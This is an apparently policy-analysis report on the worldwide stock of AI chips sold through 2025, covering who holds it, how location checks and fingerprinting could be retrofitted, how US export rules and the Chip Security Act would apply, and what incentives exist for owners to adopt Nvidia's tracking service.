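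It is usually clear who owns rented chips, but not who uses them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. ChinaTalk also scales up the total from known projects to account for undiscovered ones, so its estimate has much the same weakness as the smuggling estimates.

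*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a far wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is all the chips sold through 2025, minus those bought by China, those held by companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American AI developers use. That is the most that cloud companies could conceivably rent to Chinese customers, and King thinks the real figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Cloud companies could presumably narrow the range from their billing records, but King knows of none that tells the US government how much it rents to Chinese customers.

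ChinaTalk estimates China's total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). It reached almost the same total in a separate analysis of how much computing power China's AI models and their users need. Other companies own more than a third of the estimated total.

### The stock by holder

The first seven rows of the table add up to the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The last two rows are not part of that total, because the Hong Kong figure is from November 2026 and the earlier rows already include the rented chips under the cloud companies that own them.

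| Holder | H100e (millions) | Quality of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.4 | Good for the total, weaker for each company's share |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Good, from its own disclosures |
| xAI and Tesla | 0.7 | Fairly good, from data-centre capacity and a company statement |
| Chinese buyers through official channels, including Huawei's customers | 1.1 | Fair for the total, poor for individual holders |
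| Other neoclouds | 1.5 to 2 (guess) | Owners and sellers have records, but there is no public list |
| Other companies, governments, universities and laboratories | 0.7 to 1.2 (guess) | Owners and sellers have records, but there is no public list |
| Buyers of chips smuggled to China | 0.66, range 0.29 to 1.6 (guess based on a model) | Poor, since sales records often end at a front company |
| Hong Kong stockpile, November 2026 | 0.6 | City reported by two anonymous sources, owners not public |
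| Chips abroad rented to Chinese companies | 1.0, range 0.6 to 1.8 (guess based on a model) | Owners mostly known, users mostly not |

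## Can identity and location checks be added to chips already sold?

Identity and location checks can be added to Nvidia's newer chips if the owner cooperates. The H100 and its successors shipped with secret keys that can be used to verify their identity over the internet, and researchers have built a working location check on H100s without changing the hardware. These chips made up about two-thirds of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. For most of the other third, there is little public evidence on whether such checks can be added.

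A retrofit would let a regulator check where a chip is without visiting every data centre.

### How the check works

The check combines a digital signature with the speed of light. Brass and Aarne described how it could work for AI chips in their 2024 report for IAPS. In outline:

1. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. The secret key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them.
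2. A trusted server in a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise, an owner could record one reply, move the chip and play the recording back.

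Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Since the signal has to go there and back, the formula is:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. Each extra millisecond of delay, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to that maximum distance. If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to compute its signature, the maximum is 200 km greater than it would be from travel time alone.

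Brass and Aarne give an example using real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes an average of 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km. Tokyo and Shanghai are both within that distance, so the measurement doesn't show whether the chip is still in Japan.

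A fast reply proves that something with access to the chip's key answered from inside the circle at that moment. It doesn't show where in the circle the chip is, who holds it or what it is computing. A slow reply proves even less, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A regulator can therefore use a fast reply to clear a chip, but should treat a slow one only as a reason to investigate further.

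This is enough for some of the most important export-control cases. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from the main island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip had not gone to mainland China if the chip's reply took less than 18 milliseconds.

### How precise can it get?

Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be, because it has to be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements in this way over the internet or satellite networks.

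A later IAPS design refines the method by having each landmark time the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only slow a signal down. The landmarks also time one another, which shows how delay relates to distance on the real networks in their region.

That calibration gives a smaller but less certain circle than the speed of light in fibre does. The design sets the limit so that about 95% of the landmarks' own measurements fall within it, so a chip at its declared location will sometimes appear to be elsewhere. To avoid false accusations, IAPS would compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings continued.

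IAPS cites one study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Any of these accuracies would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but they would be less useful near some borders, such as Poland's with the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which is about 100 km from Gdansk.

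GPS is far more precise, but its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake.

Cheating the timing check is harder. An owner can delay a chip's replies, but this only makes the circle larger. A fast private connection could fool a calibrated estimate by making a chip appear closer than it is, but signals in ordinary fibre can't travel faster than 200 km per millisecond. A regulator worried about radio or satellite links could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. The 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km, and Brass and Aarne suspected that this stricter test would fail to clear chips whose owners were honest in perhaps more than half of cases.

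The key is a bigger weakness, because if someone copied it out of the chip, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia's protections are not meant to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Brass and Aarne expected the check to deter companies that were afraid of getting caught. For a determined government, it would mainly make cheating harder.

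The check also requires an internet connection. Owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls, and some data centres have no outside connection. Those sites would need inspections or some other form of proof.

### What software, firmware and hardware can each do

An AI chip usually has no internet connection of its own, so the server's ordinary processor, called the host, relays messages to and from it. The easiest retrofit is therefore a program that the owner installs on the host. The program can list the chips in the server, request signatures from them and forward the results.

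However, a program on the host cannot make up for a missing key. If the chip can't sign messages, a regulator has to rely on data from the host, which the owner controls. Even when the chip has a key, the host must only relay the signed messages and be unable to copy the key, because otherwise a signature would no longer show where the chip was.

A firmware update can change what the chip itself does. For example, the maker could add a restricted channel for answering location challenges quickly. Brass and Aarne thought the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support a location check after such an update.

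The owner still has to install the update, though, and might later try to go back to an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100s appear to have protection against this, but that it is probably too weak, so new chips could be necessary.

Some features do require new hardware. No update can add a tamper-resistant enclosure or more secure key storage to a chip already in a rack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses chips that would detect their own location and restrict themselves in forbidden countries. Such a chip would need much stronger protection than one that only responds to checks, because its owner would have more reason to tamper with it.

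A maker could send a key to an older chip that doesn't have one, but it would have no reliable way of knowing which chip had received it unless someone first identified the chip in person or through an inspection. This is why a key installed at the factory is so valuable, even if nobody planned to use it for tracking.

### Which chips already have what they need?

| Chip | H100e sold by end of 2025 (millions) | Device key | Attestation | Location check |
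|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | Unclear | Unclear, and Fleet Intelligence does not cover these chips | None reported |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 and H20 | 4.6 | Yes, at least on the H100 | Yes, but not through Fleet Intelligence | Prototype on H100s |
| Nvidia Blackwell and later | 8.7 | Yes | Yes | Shown by Nvidia |
| AMD | 1.2 | Probably | Unclear | None reported |
| Google and Amazon | 4.8 to 4.9 | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
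| Huawei | 0.7 | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |

Nvidia's documents seem inconsistent about the second row, the Hopper generation. Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). Nvidia says the service supports Hopper, Blackwell and its newest generation, Vera Rubin, but that attestation is "only supported on Vera Rubin and Blackwell".

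On those two generations, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and a program on the host collects them. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats this check every day, or whenever the owner asks.

Yet developers can already do much the same with the H100. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says the process is identical for a single Hopper chip and requires no code changes. Intel also runs an attestation service that accepts both the H100 and Blackwell's B200, so Nvidia doesn't have to be the only company checking the chips.

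The limit therefore seems to come from Fleet Intelligence, not the H100. Nvidia doesn't explain it, but one plausible reason is that the company developed Hopper's attestation for confidential computing, a special mode that shields data from whoever runs the server, while a monitoring service has to work on chips in ordinary use. If so, adding Hopper support might take some engineering work or require owners to change how they run their chips.

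Transformer reports that developers have shown a delay-based location check working on H100s, with Google's cloud service providing the landmarks. Avellar describes the H100 prototype as rudimentary. The prototype shows that the hardware can run the check, but not how often the check would give false alarms across thousands of data centres.

By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said Blackwell chips would get the feature first because they had more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, the generation of the A100. The company was still examining options for the two older generations.

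Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence doesn't mention timing, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays to assess where chips are. Without attestation, the service would presumably measure delays to the server that holds a Hopper chip, with no cryptographic proof that the chip was there.

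There is little evidence about the other makers' chips. Brass and Aarne say only that AMD's GPUs likely contain a security processor that could be used for these checks. For Google and Amazon, the lack of evidence matters less than it appears from the table, because a regulator could start with the companies' own inventories. Any update for Huawei's chips would naturally come from Huawei, so a retrofit would depend on the Chinese government's consent.

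The A100 and A800 add little computing power, but a regulator trying to find every chip would still have to account for about a million of them.

### Recognising a chip without its key

A chip with no usable key may still be recognisable by its physical quirks. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the tiny differences affect how fast their parts respond.

Tee and Happel turned these differences into a fingerprint. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, controls which units take part in each race and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner can't simply replay an old one.

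The researchers tested the program on 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the chip's registered record, and the other two tested whether the program could recognise the chip. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

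The results are impressive for such a simple method, but 24 chips is a tiny sample compared with the millions in use. A large register would contain many more chips with similar fingerprints. This problem is smaller if the owner says which chip is answering, because the regulator then needs to compare the fingerprint with only one record. But the regulator would still need to know how often a different chip could pass as the right one, which a test on 24 chips can't show.

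Tee and Happel did not test whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport or a restart, or at different temperatures. They tested only H200s, whose generation already has keys. The method would be most useful for older chips, but its accuracy on an A100 is unknown.

Each fingerprinting run also takes about 2.9 seconds, while the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. If an owner could make the program finish 1% faster than expected, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide 2,900 km of distance. Fingerprinting may therefore work better for identifying chips during an inspection than for locating them remotely.

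The biggest obstacle for chips already sold is registration. Tee and Happel want the maker to record each chip's fingerprints before selling it. For a chip already in use, someone would have to record them later, after confirming which chip it was. Checking a chip weekly for five years would require about 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registration would occupy each chip for about 100 minutes. A cooperative owner could tolerate that, but registration wouldn't help anyone find a chip that had disappeared before it was registered.

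### How much would a retrofit cost, and how long would it take?

In the first cost estimate, Brass and Aarne thought a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, setting up 50 landmarks and running them for three years would cost about $400,000 to $1.1 million.

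Later estimates assume a larger and more expensive network. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar gives the same annual range, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. More landmark servers would locate chips more precisely, especially near borders.

Even the highest estimate comes to only about $1.20 a year for each AI chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The estimates cover the firmware and the servers, but not the time owners would spend installing updates or the cost of investigating false alarms. For a system covering millions of chips, those costs could easily exceed the cost of the network.

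Estimates of the time required vary more. IAPS has suggested that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Avellar lists the method among those that governments and companies could implement in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. A retrofit does not change a chip's design, so some critics' argument that major design changes take two to three years is not a good objection to it.

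The estimates probably differ partly because "finished" can mean anything from a working update to a tested worldwide network. Nvidia's progress fits both the optimistic and the cautious view. It released Fleet Intelligence quickly, about five months after news of the private demonstrations, but the release left Hopper without attestation and the A100 without any support.

### The dispute over feasibility

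Nvidia and its trade associations have publicly expressed much more doubt about these checks than the engineering evidence suggests is warranted. In 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them. In a letter to Congress that year, CCIA and other technology trade associations called the requirements in the Chip Security Act untested and asked lawmakers to have government and industry experts evaluate the technology first.

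In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, again opposed the bill, objecting to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA 2026).

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

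Foster supports the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is not conclusive, but it is consistent with what Nvidia has since built. An advocacy page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". It is now hard to argue that a basic location check is infeasible for Blackwell. The objection that such checks are untested is also weaker than it was in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by late November 2026.

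The industry has a stronger case on scale and security. A check that works for willing customers could still produce too many false alarms to support penalties, and nobody has published results from a test against owners who were trying to cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that American and allied governments and militaries use the same chips in their systems, and that a flaw in the tracking mechanism could reveal those chips' locations to an attacker.

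Supporters reply that a location check would add little, because modern GPUs already have attestation and send their owners data on temperature and power use. This argument is reasonable for a company that already uses those features over the internet, but less convincing for an owner who has kept the chips isolated and would have to open a new connection.

Much of the argument is about what Nvidia could do for future exports, and Foster's account, as reported, doesn't say which chip generations the company's representatives meant. For chips already sold, the most useful evidence would be a public trial on Hopper chips in ordinary data centres in several countries, with a separate team trying to fool the checks. Hopper suits this trial because millions of its chips are in use without tracking and the generation is new enough to have the keys.

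## Do export rules and proposed laws reach chips already sold?

US export rules mainly affect a chip abroad when it crosses another border, gets a new user or is put to a new use. New rules usually don't affect a chip that stays in the same rack, doing the same work for the same company. The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting diversion. Its June 2026 version would likewise cover old chips abroad only when they are resold or moved, and it would not cover chips in the United States.

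### What brings an old chip back under the rules

Export controls don't end with the first sale. A controlled chip stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, but its owner usually has to act only when one of these applies:

- Re-export: someone sends the chip from one foreign country to another. This counts even if the same company owns it at both ends.
- In-country transfer: the chip gets a new end user inside the same foreign country.
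- Change of end use: the law treats this as an in-country transfer too. A company that switches a server from weather forecasting to weapons design can trigger the rules without selling or moving anything.
- Licence conditions: if BIS licensed the original sale, the conditions it attached still apply. They might forbid resale, for example, or require regular reports.

Whether the first three events require a licence depends on the chip, the country, the user and the use. Under the October 2023 rules, for instance, a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it operates, so a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur can require one.

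Smuggled chips are a special case because BIS's regulations forbid anyone to buy, sell, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that its export broke the rules. A smuggled chip therefore doesn't become legal with time, but the rule is hard to enforce if the agency can't find the chip.

### Three old servers

Suppose a rule taking effect on January 1, 2028 requires a location check for any AI chip that someone re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Three companies each own an H100 server bought in 2024.

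The first server stays in the Malaysian state of Johor, with the same user and use. The new rule doesn't apply to it. If the owner bought it without a licence, there are no licence conditions to enforce either.

The second server is also in Malaysia, and its owner sells it to another Malaysian company in March 2028. The sale changes the end user, so it is an in-country transfer and the server needs a location check. If the owner had sold it in December 2027, the rule would not have applied until the next resale or move.

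The third server belongs to a Singaporean company, which ships it to its own data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. The rule applies because shipping the server to another country is a re-export, even though its owner and the work it does stay the same.

Batam is only about 20 km from Singapore. The owner of the first server could truck it 300 km from Johor to Kuala Lumpur without triggering anything. These triggers suit a system meant to stop forbidden transfers, but they would leave large gaps in a register of chip locations.

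### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the June text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any AI chip "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". The second and third servers would need one, but the first would not.

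The text allows mechanisms other than software, such as periodic audits at the user's site, so the owner of an A100 with no usable secret key could still comply. An American company could instead attest that it can account for all its chips abroad, if it continuously controls them, including their repair and disposal. The other options are ping-based location verification and any method the Secretary finds convincing.

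Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

The June text also leaves open who would have to comply. It would require Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the requirement should cover. For a new chip, the obvious candidate is the company that designs or exports it. But the seller of the second server may be a small Malaysian firm that can't write firmware, and Nvidia has no part in that sale and may not know about it.

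Several limits matter for the existing stock:

- The Act would not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, where most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up.
- It would not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. Old chips would have to rely on software, firmware or inspections.
- It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any other mechanism that may hinder how a chip works.
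- It covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes gaming cards.

Chips in the United States are excluded only while they stay in the country. If a cloud company in Virginia sells its retired H100s to a buyer in Malaysia after the rule takes effect, the sale is an export, so the chips need a mechanism.

### Could Commerce check chips exported before the law?

Another clause might apply to the first server. In carrying out the requirement, the Secretary could verify who owns a chip that "has been exported" and where it is. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. The clause gives no cut-off date and doesn't say whether these powers cover chips exported before the Act became law.

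The verb tenses favour a broad reading that includes chips already sold. "Has been exported" describes a completed event, so it fits an H100 that reached Johor in 2024. The main requirement, by contrast, applies to a chip that "is exported". In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law about a person who "travels" between states did not cover journeys made before the law took effect. The bill also defines the chips it covers by their export classification, regardless of when they were sold.

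An owner could reply that the Secretary has these powers only "in carrying out this subsection", which is mainly about securing chips exported or transferred in future. On that view, Commerce couldn't use the powers to check a chip that isn't required to have a mechanism.

The power to demand information is even narrower. It applies to people involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing a chip "being exported", re-exported or transferred, which suggests a transaction in progress. So Commerce could probably verify and record an old server it already knew about, but it would have a weaker case under this clause for making the original seller disclose the sale. That is a serious weakness because a register of old chips would have to start from sales records.

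An earlier version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was a discussion draft from that August. It would have let Commerce demand information from anyone who "has been granted" an export licence or other authorisation. That wording fits past sales better, but it would miss sales that never needed permission. A bracketed note in the draft, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", shows that the drafters had not settled the details.

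Congress could settle the matter by stating in the bill that the powers cover chips exported before enactment. It could also require Commerce to keep the record. Rehman objects that the committee version only permits Commerce to keep one. The June text also makes it optional.

### How the deadlines grew

The version of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, according to Rehman. By August the draft allowed a year, and the versions from 2026 kept that deadline. Other provisions became weaker as well:

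| Provision | May 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Required, within 180 days | Required from licence holders, within 1 year | Required in the final rule, within 1 year | Optional in the final rule |
| Assessment of better mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
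| Requirement to adopt better mechanisms | Mandatory | Mandatory if Commerce identifies any | Optional | Optional |

If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of December. Under the 180-day deadline, the requirement would have started around the end of June 2027, so the change gives companies six more months to export chips without a mechanism.

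These are maximum times, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman suspects that chip industry lobbying lengthened them. Commerce also needs time because the June text requires it to consult chip companies, security experts and the public before it chooses a mechanism. But audits and company attestations use existing methods, so they probably don't need a full year.

Later improvements would take longer to reach old chips. Commerce could spend two years on the assessment and up to two more before requiring a better mechanism. The June text would then apply that requirement only "at the time" of an export, re-export or in-country transfer.

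### Where the bill stands

As of December 4, 2026, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Its supporters want to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act in March. In July, senior senators planned to add the Act to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished. The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, MeriTalk reported. The next day, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the Senate bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

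In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described three chip measures as slated for "possible inclusion". Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on December 3.

Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act in the package, and Bloomberg expected the text as soon as that week. Both chambers would still have to pass the package, and the president would have to sign it.

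The final text may differ from the June version, and small changes could matter a lot for old chips. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It is unclear from this description whether Commerce could also check chips exported years earlier.

### What BIS could require without a new law

Under existing law, BIS could ask Nvidia and the American server makers which customers bought their old chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's regulations, lets Commerce demand records and other information from anyone subject to it and carry out checks after shipment.

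There is good reason to request export records soon, because exporters generally have to keep them for only five years. A company that exported H100s in early 2023 could lawfully discard the paperwork in early 2028. If the Chip Security Act became law at the end of 2026 and Commerce took the full year it is allowed to write the final rule, the rule would arrive just as exporters could begin discarding the oldest H100 records.

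BIS could also require notice of later sales. Grunewald and Fist, whose CNAS report estimated smuggling in 2024, propose that owners notify BIS when they transfer ownership of AI chips. A notice could give the chips' serial numbers, the buyer and the new address. The requirement would work for an A100 as well as for a Blackwell, because it doesn't depend on anything inside the chip.

Of the three servers, only the one resold in Malaysia would be covered by a requirement to notify BIS of ownership transfers. BIS would need to require a separate notice of re-exports to cover the move to Batam, and neither requirement would cover the server that stayed in Johor. A smuggler is unlikely to file an honest notice, but failing to file would itself be a violation, which investigators could pursue even if they couldn't prove where the chips had gone.

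BIS would have to draft such a rule carefully, because a change of ownership alone does not trigger its existing controls. If a finance company buys a server and leases it back to the firm already using it, the user and the use stay the same, so the sale is not an in-country transfer. BIS could easily cover this case in the conditions of a new licence. For chips that companies bought without a licence, it would need a general rule, which it might have trouble enforcing against a foreign owner with no business in the United States.

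BIS can act quickly when it deals with a single American company. Its August 2022 restriction on Nvidia's sales to China came six weeks before the general rule. A similar instruction could affect Nvidia's next shipment, but it wouldn't bind a reseller in Malaysia that already has Nvidia chips.

### Chips made abroad

US jurisdiction is simplest to establish for a chip that has passed through the United States. For a foreign-made chip, it can depend on how much controlled American content the chip contains, or on the foreign direct product rule. That rule covers certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, often only when they are going to a country or company named in the rule.

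This matters even for Nvidia because factories in Taiwan make most of its AI chips. If a server went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, a lawyer would have to check whether the rule covered that destination and buyer before concluding that a local resale was an in-country transfer under US law. BIS could remove the doubt by extending the rule to AI chips worldwide.

Chips designed by foreign companies are much harder for US rules to reach. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology without permission. The warning may deter companies that do business in the United States, but it gives BIS no practical way to inspect an Ascend server in Shanghai, and a Chinese owner has little reason to file a notice with the US government.

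Huizenga's 2025 draft would have expressly let Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule for competing foreign chips. His 2026 amendment drops that clause but requires Commerce to assess those chips every year. It also allows Commerce to waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if existing export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A waiver could end the tracking requirement for American chips, including old ones that change hands, while the foreign chips that prompted it remained untracked.

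## Will owners install tracking software on chips they already have?

Most owners haven't installed tracking software yet. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026, less than 1% of the AI chips the company had sold. Owners who want to keep buying from Nvidia will probably install the tool if the company insists. Nvidia has little leverage over people who hold smuggled chips, because most of them don't buy from it.

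### From option to requirement

Nvidia first promoted the tool as a way to keep data centres running smoothly. Its December 2025 announcement was mostly about power spikes, overheating and failing parts, although customers had already seen the location feature in private demonstrations. Owners would choose whether to install the tool, which could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the location feature a possible deterrent to smuggling, but smugglers can easily avoid it by not installing the tool.

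In May 2026, Nvidia began offering the service free to owners of its data-centre GPUs. The neoclouds Lambda and IREN had tested it, and Lambda's chief scientist praised its early warnings of hardware failures. Those warnings give an honest owner a reason to install it, although a large company with its own monitoring would gain less.

In November, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian providers to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

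The announcement gave no start date and no list of chip generations. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also hasn't explained what happens to companies that refuse. The announcement also left open whether the requirement covers chips already delivered, which matters most for the existing stock. If a Malaysian neocloud with 5,000 H100s orders 10,000 Blackwells and Nvidia requires it to enrol only the new chips, the H100s stay untracked.

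The version of Fleet Intelligence that Nvidia released in May didn't support the A100, but the release notes show that version 1.4 added it, along with the L40 and L40S. The service can therefore list both A100s and H100s, though still without attestation.

### How much of the stock does it cover?

Nvidia had sold about 10.4 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so 100,000 enrolled chips would be about 1% of that total. That overstates the share of those chips that are enrolled, because some of the enrolled chips were probably sold in 2026.

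A rough estimate is that Nvidia had sold nearly 16 million chips by the end of September 2026. This assumes that Nvidia still had 67% of the extrapolated world total of 40 million H100e, or about 27 million H100e. That is some 13 million more than at the end of 2025. If the increase came entirely from ordinary Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, Nvidia had sold another 5.3 million chips.

- In chips, coverage was 100,000 ÷ 15.7 million, or about 0.6%.
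- In computing power, it was about 0.4% if the enrolled chips were all H100s and 0.9% if they were all Blackwells. Nvidia hasn't published the mix.

Nvidia runs more GPUs than that itself. In May it put the fleet in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, at "hundreds of thousands".

Coverage could grow quickly from such a low base. Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, expects to have more than 48,000 GPUs after an expansion in early 2027 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia*, 2026). Enrolling those GPUs would add almost half as many chips as the service covered in November.

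But even if the new requirement had led every foreign neocloud to enroll every chip it held at the end of 2025, the service would have covered at most about 15% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by then. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave held perhaps 1.5 to 2 million H100e, and some of those companies are American. Still, the service would have covered many of the Southeast Asian companies that matter most for smuggling.

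### What could persuade existing owners?

Nvidia's best way to get owners to install tracking software is to tie it to their next order. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helps his customers get approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". This works on cloud companies that are still growing, but not on owners that have stopped buying, have switched to another chipmaker or get their chips from smugglers.

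Cloud contracts could impose checks on chips that are already in use. Nvidia has been willing to set demanding terms for its partners. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a demand that data-centre partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia also rents computing power from its partners, and its requirements for those clouds include a permanent ID for each machine and firmware attested at start-up (Nvidia, 2026). An AI developer that rents thousands of old H100s could ask for similar checks. Such contracts would not cover companies that use their own chips, or cloud companies whose customers want to stay hidden.

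Lenders have their own reason to want tracking, because a bank that lends against a neocloud's GPUs wants to know that the collateral is still there. Nvidia's deal with Aolani includes credit support and revenue sharing, and Nvidia could make enrolment a condition of such help. A lender can also ask for tracking when a company refinances, so the requirement can cover chips the company already owns. But lenders have no such leverage over a hyperscaler with plenty of cash or a small firm that has paid off its A100s.

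Insurers could offer cheaper theft insurance for enrolled servers. That might persuade small and medium-sized cloud companies, but governments and very large companies often cover such losses themselves. Buyers of smuggled chips are also unlikely to describe them honestly to an insurer.

Warranties and repairs mainly give Nvidia and the server makers influence over owners of newer chips. A three-year warranty on an H100 bought in early 2023 has already run out. The makers may be unable to add conditions to a warranty they have already sold, though they could offer extra cover to owners who enrol in tracking. Smugglers' customers can get repairs elsewhere. Reuters reported in 2025 that small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips.

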